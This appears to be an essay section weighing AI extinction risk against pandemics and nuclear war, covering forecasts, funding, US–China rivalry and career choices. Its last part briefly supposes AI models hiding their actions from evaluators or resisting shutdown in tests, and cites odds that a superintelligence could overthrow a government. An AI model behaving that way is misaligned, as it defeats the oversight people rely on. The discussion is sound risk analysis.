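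The group's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, which they later revised to 75%. Progress at that pace is still very fast. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), so it could move again.

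Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both thought either forecast was alarming enough to require a serious plan.

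The podcaster Patel also changed position, writing in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that superintelligence had seemed most of a decade away at the start of the year but now seemed likely by 2030. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke to Patel as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, and said that no single current method has better than even odds of controlling such a system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

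The timing of a risk affects priorities even if the total risk stays the same. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each have a 3% chance of causing extinction in the next 100 years, but all the AI risk falls in the first ten years while the pandemic risk is spread evenly. AI is then ten times as dangerous as pandemics in the coming decade. Postponing all pandemic work for ten years would leave 0.3 percentage points of risk unaddressed, while postponing all AI work would leave the full 3.

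Very early dates also limit what anyone can do. A five-year research project would finish too late to help with a danger that arrives in 2027, so the sooner people expect the danger, the stronger the case for quick measures such as better security at AI companies. Someone who expects it in 2040 has more reason to train new researchers, and to worry about a pandemic or a war that comes first.

### AI's share of total risk

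Ord and the two groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament disagree greatly about how likely AI is to end humanity, but much less about how that risk compares with others.

| | Ord | XPT experts | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 6% | 1% |
| AI's share | 60% | 50% | 38% |

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 26 times the superforecasters', but AI's share of total risk differs much less, at 60% for Ord and 38% for the superforecasters. These shares are rough because Ord's estimates cover a different period and outcome from the tournament's, and the experts' figures for AI risk and total risk come from different groups of people. The tournament's forecasts also predate ChatGPT.

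Suppose a foundation doubts Ord's estimate of the risk from AI but accepts his estimates for every other risk. It divides $100 million among the risks in proportion to their size.

| Chance the foundation gives to AI catastrophe | Money for AI | Money for engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord) | $60 million | $20 million |
| 3% (XPT experts) | $31 million | $34 million |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $5 million | $47 million |

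Changing one disputed number cuts AI's budget by more than 90%, but the foundation would then be mixing two very different outlooks. Superforecasters thought every kind of extinction unlikely, and their estimates for pathogens add up to only about 0.01%. AI is roughly thirty times as likely as a pandemic to cause extinction by their estimates, compared with three times by Ord's. A donor persuaded by the superforecasters' scepticism about AI should therefore check their estimates for other risks before moving the money to biology.

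The ranking changes again for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. Nuclear war accounts for 44% of the superforecasters' total and AI for 23%, but AI's share of the experts' total is 60%. A government that accepts the superforecasters' numbers and wants to prevent mass death, whether or not humanity would survive it, could therefore reasonably put nuclear war ahead of AI.

### How war and rivalry could make AI more dangerous

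AI may worsen other crises, and they may also increase the risks from AI. A company that fears losing a race or a government that fears losing a war has less time for testing. Grey and Segerie call such pressures risk amplifiers because they make misuse, misalignment and systemic harm more likely.

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the US Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's model Claude in a dispute over safety limits and labelled the company a supply chain risk. The same day, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for use on classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety worries, but a company watching this would learn that refusing may lose it a customer and change little else. Anthropic has written that, without global coordination, companies and governments will have to make difficult safety decisions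 under competitive and geopolitical pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

Theft is a second route. Christiano argues that if China stole a superintelligence while American companies were still developing it, those companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. He wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Such an agreement would require some trust between the two countries. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about much else, both thought the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty might be necessary.

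People who work on peace and diplomacy can therefore claim to be doing AI safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from AI is 4% if the United States and China reach an agreement and 12% if they don't, and that the chance of an agreement is 25%. The overall risk from AI is then 10%. Raising the chance of an agreement to 35% would cut that risk by 0.8 percentage points, which is eight times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. Raising the chance from 25% to only 25.1% would reduce existential risk by 80 times as much as eliminating the risk from asteroids.

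The claim holds only where the work has a definite route to making AI safer, and enough time to do so. Diplomats who arrange talks between the two governments on checking each other's data centres have such a route. A twenty-year programme to strengthen local democracy might make AI safer under Erdil's forecast, but not if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. Conflict can also raise the risk from AI in some ways and lower it in others. A war that destroyed chip factories would slow AI development, but it would also give generals a reason to use the AI they had with fewer checks.

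### Where money and careers go

Funders and career advisers who worry about extinction have shifted their focus towards AI. In 2025 the British careers non-profit 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate its new work on the arrival of very advanced AI, while leaving its older advice on other problems available online. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving that November, has a large programme on AI but also funds work against pandemics.

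Other funding goes to work on how AI interacts with older threats. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its warnings about AI, funded an 18-month project by the Federation of American Scientists on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The project's guide for officials, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), is mostly about AI making existing dangers worse, so funders on both sides of the dispute can end up paying for the same work.

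A serious objection to concentrating on AI is that the people who do it tend to read the same forecasts and know one another. If those forecasts are wrong, the funders, advisers and researchers they support will all make the same mistake. Work on nuclear risk, which had already lost its largest private funder, would be slow to rebuild. Career changes are also hard to reverse, and it seems unwise to abandon a medical degree because of a forecast that moved by more than a year in one quarter.

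Advice for the average person may also be bad for a particular one. Suppose a virologist would be ten times as useful in biosecurity as in AI, and that progress is equally easy in both fields. On Ord's figures, where AI is three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics, the virologist should stay in biosecurity. On the superforecasters' figures, where the ratio is about thirty, the virologist should switch to AI, even though these are the forecasters who thought AI least dangerous. This surprising result is a good reason to distrust any simple rule for turning estimates of extinction risk into career advice.

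### What would change a reasonable person's mind

Events before 2029 will provide an early test of the forecasts. If we take Kokotajlo's chance of an intelligence explosion before then as 50% and Erdil's as 20%, someone who now trusts the two equally should be 71% confident in Kokotajlo's forecast if the explosion happens and 62% confident in Erdil's if it doesn't. So if none happens, that would be only mild evidence for Erdil's longer forecast. The evidence would be stronger if the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic had also faded, or had never appeared at other companies.

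The early arrival of advanced AI would not show whether people could control it. The view that AI is the dominant risk would gain much more support if models became harder to supervise as they grew more capable, especially if they hid their actions from evaluators or resisted being switched off in realistic tests. It would lose support if the rule-breaking of 2026 became rare in much stronger models and outside testers with full access confirmed this.

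Experiments would provide the most useful evidence on the multiplier view. Researchers could give some novices access to AI and others only the internet, then compare how far each group got with a harmless version of a dangerous laboratory task. They could also run war games with and without AI advice and count the false alarms players acted on. Large differences would justify putting AI specialists in every biosecurity and nuclear team. The case for doing so would be weaker if AI helped defenders at least as much as attackers.

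If AI progress slowed, AI systems stayed under control and the experiments found little effect, there would be more reason to treat AI as one risk among many. The Federation of American Scientists advises officials to ask whether such evidence is likely to arrive in time for them to change course. Experiments with novices take months and could begin now, but proof that a superintelligence is uncontrollable might come only after someone had built one.
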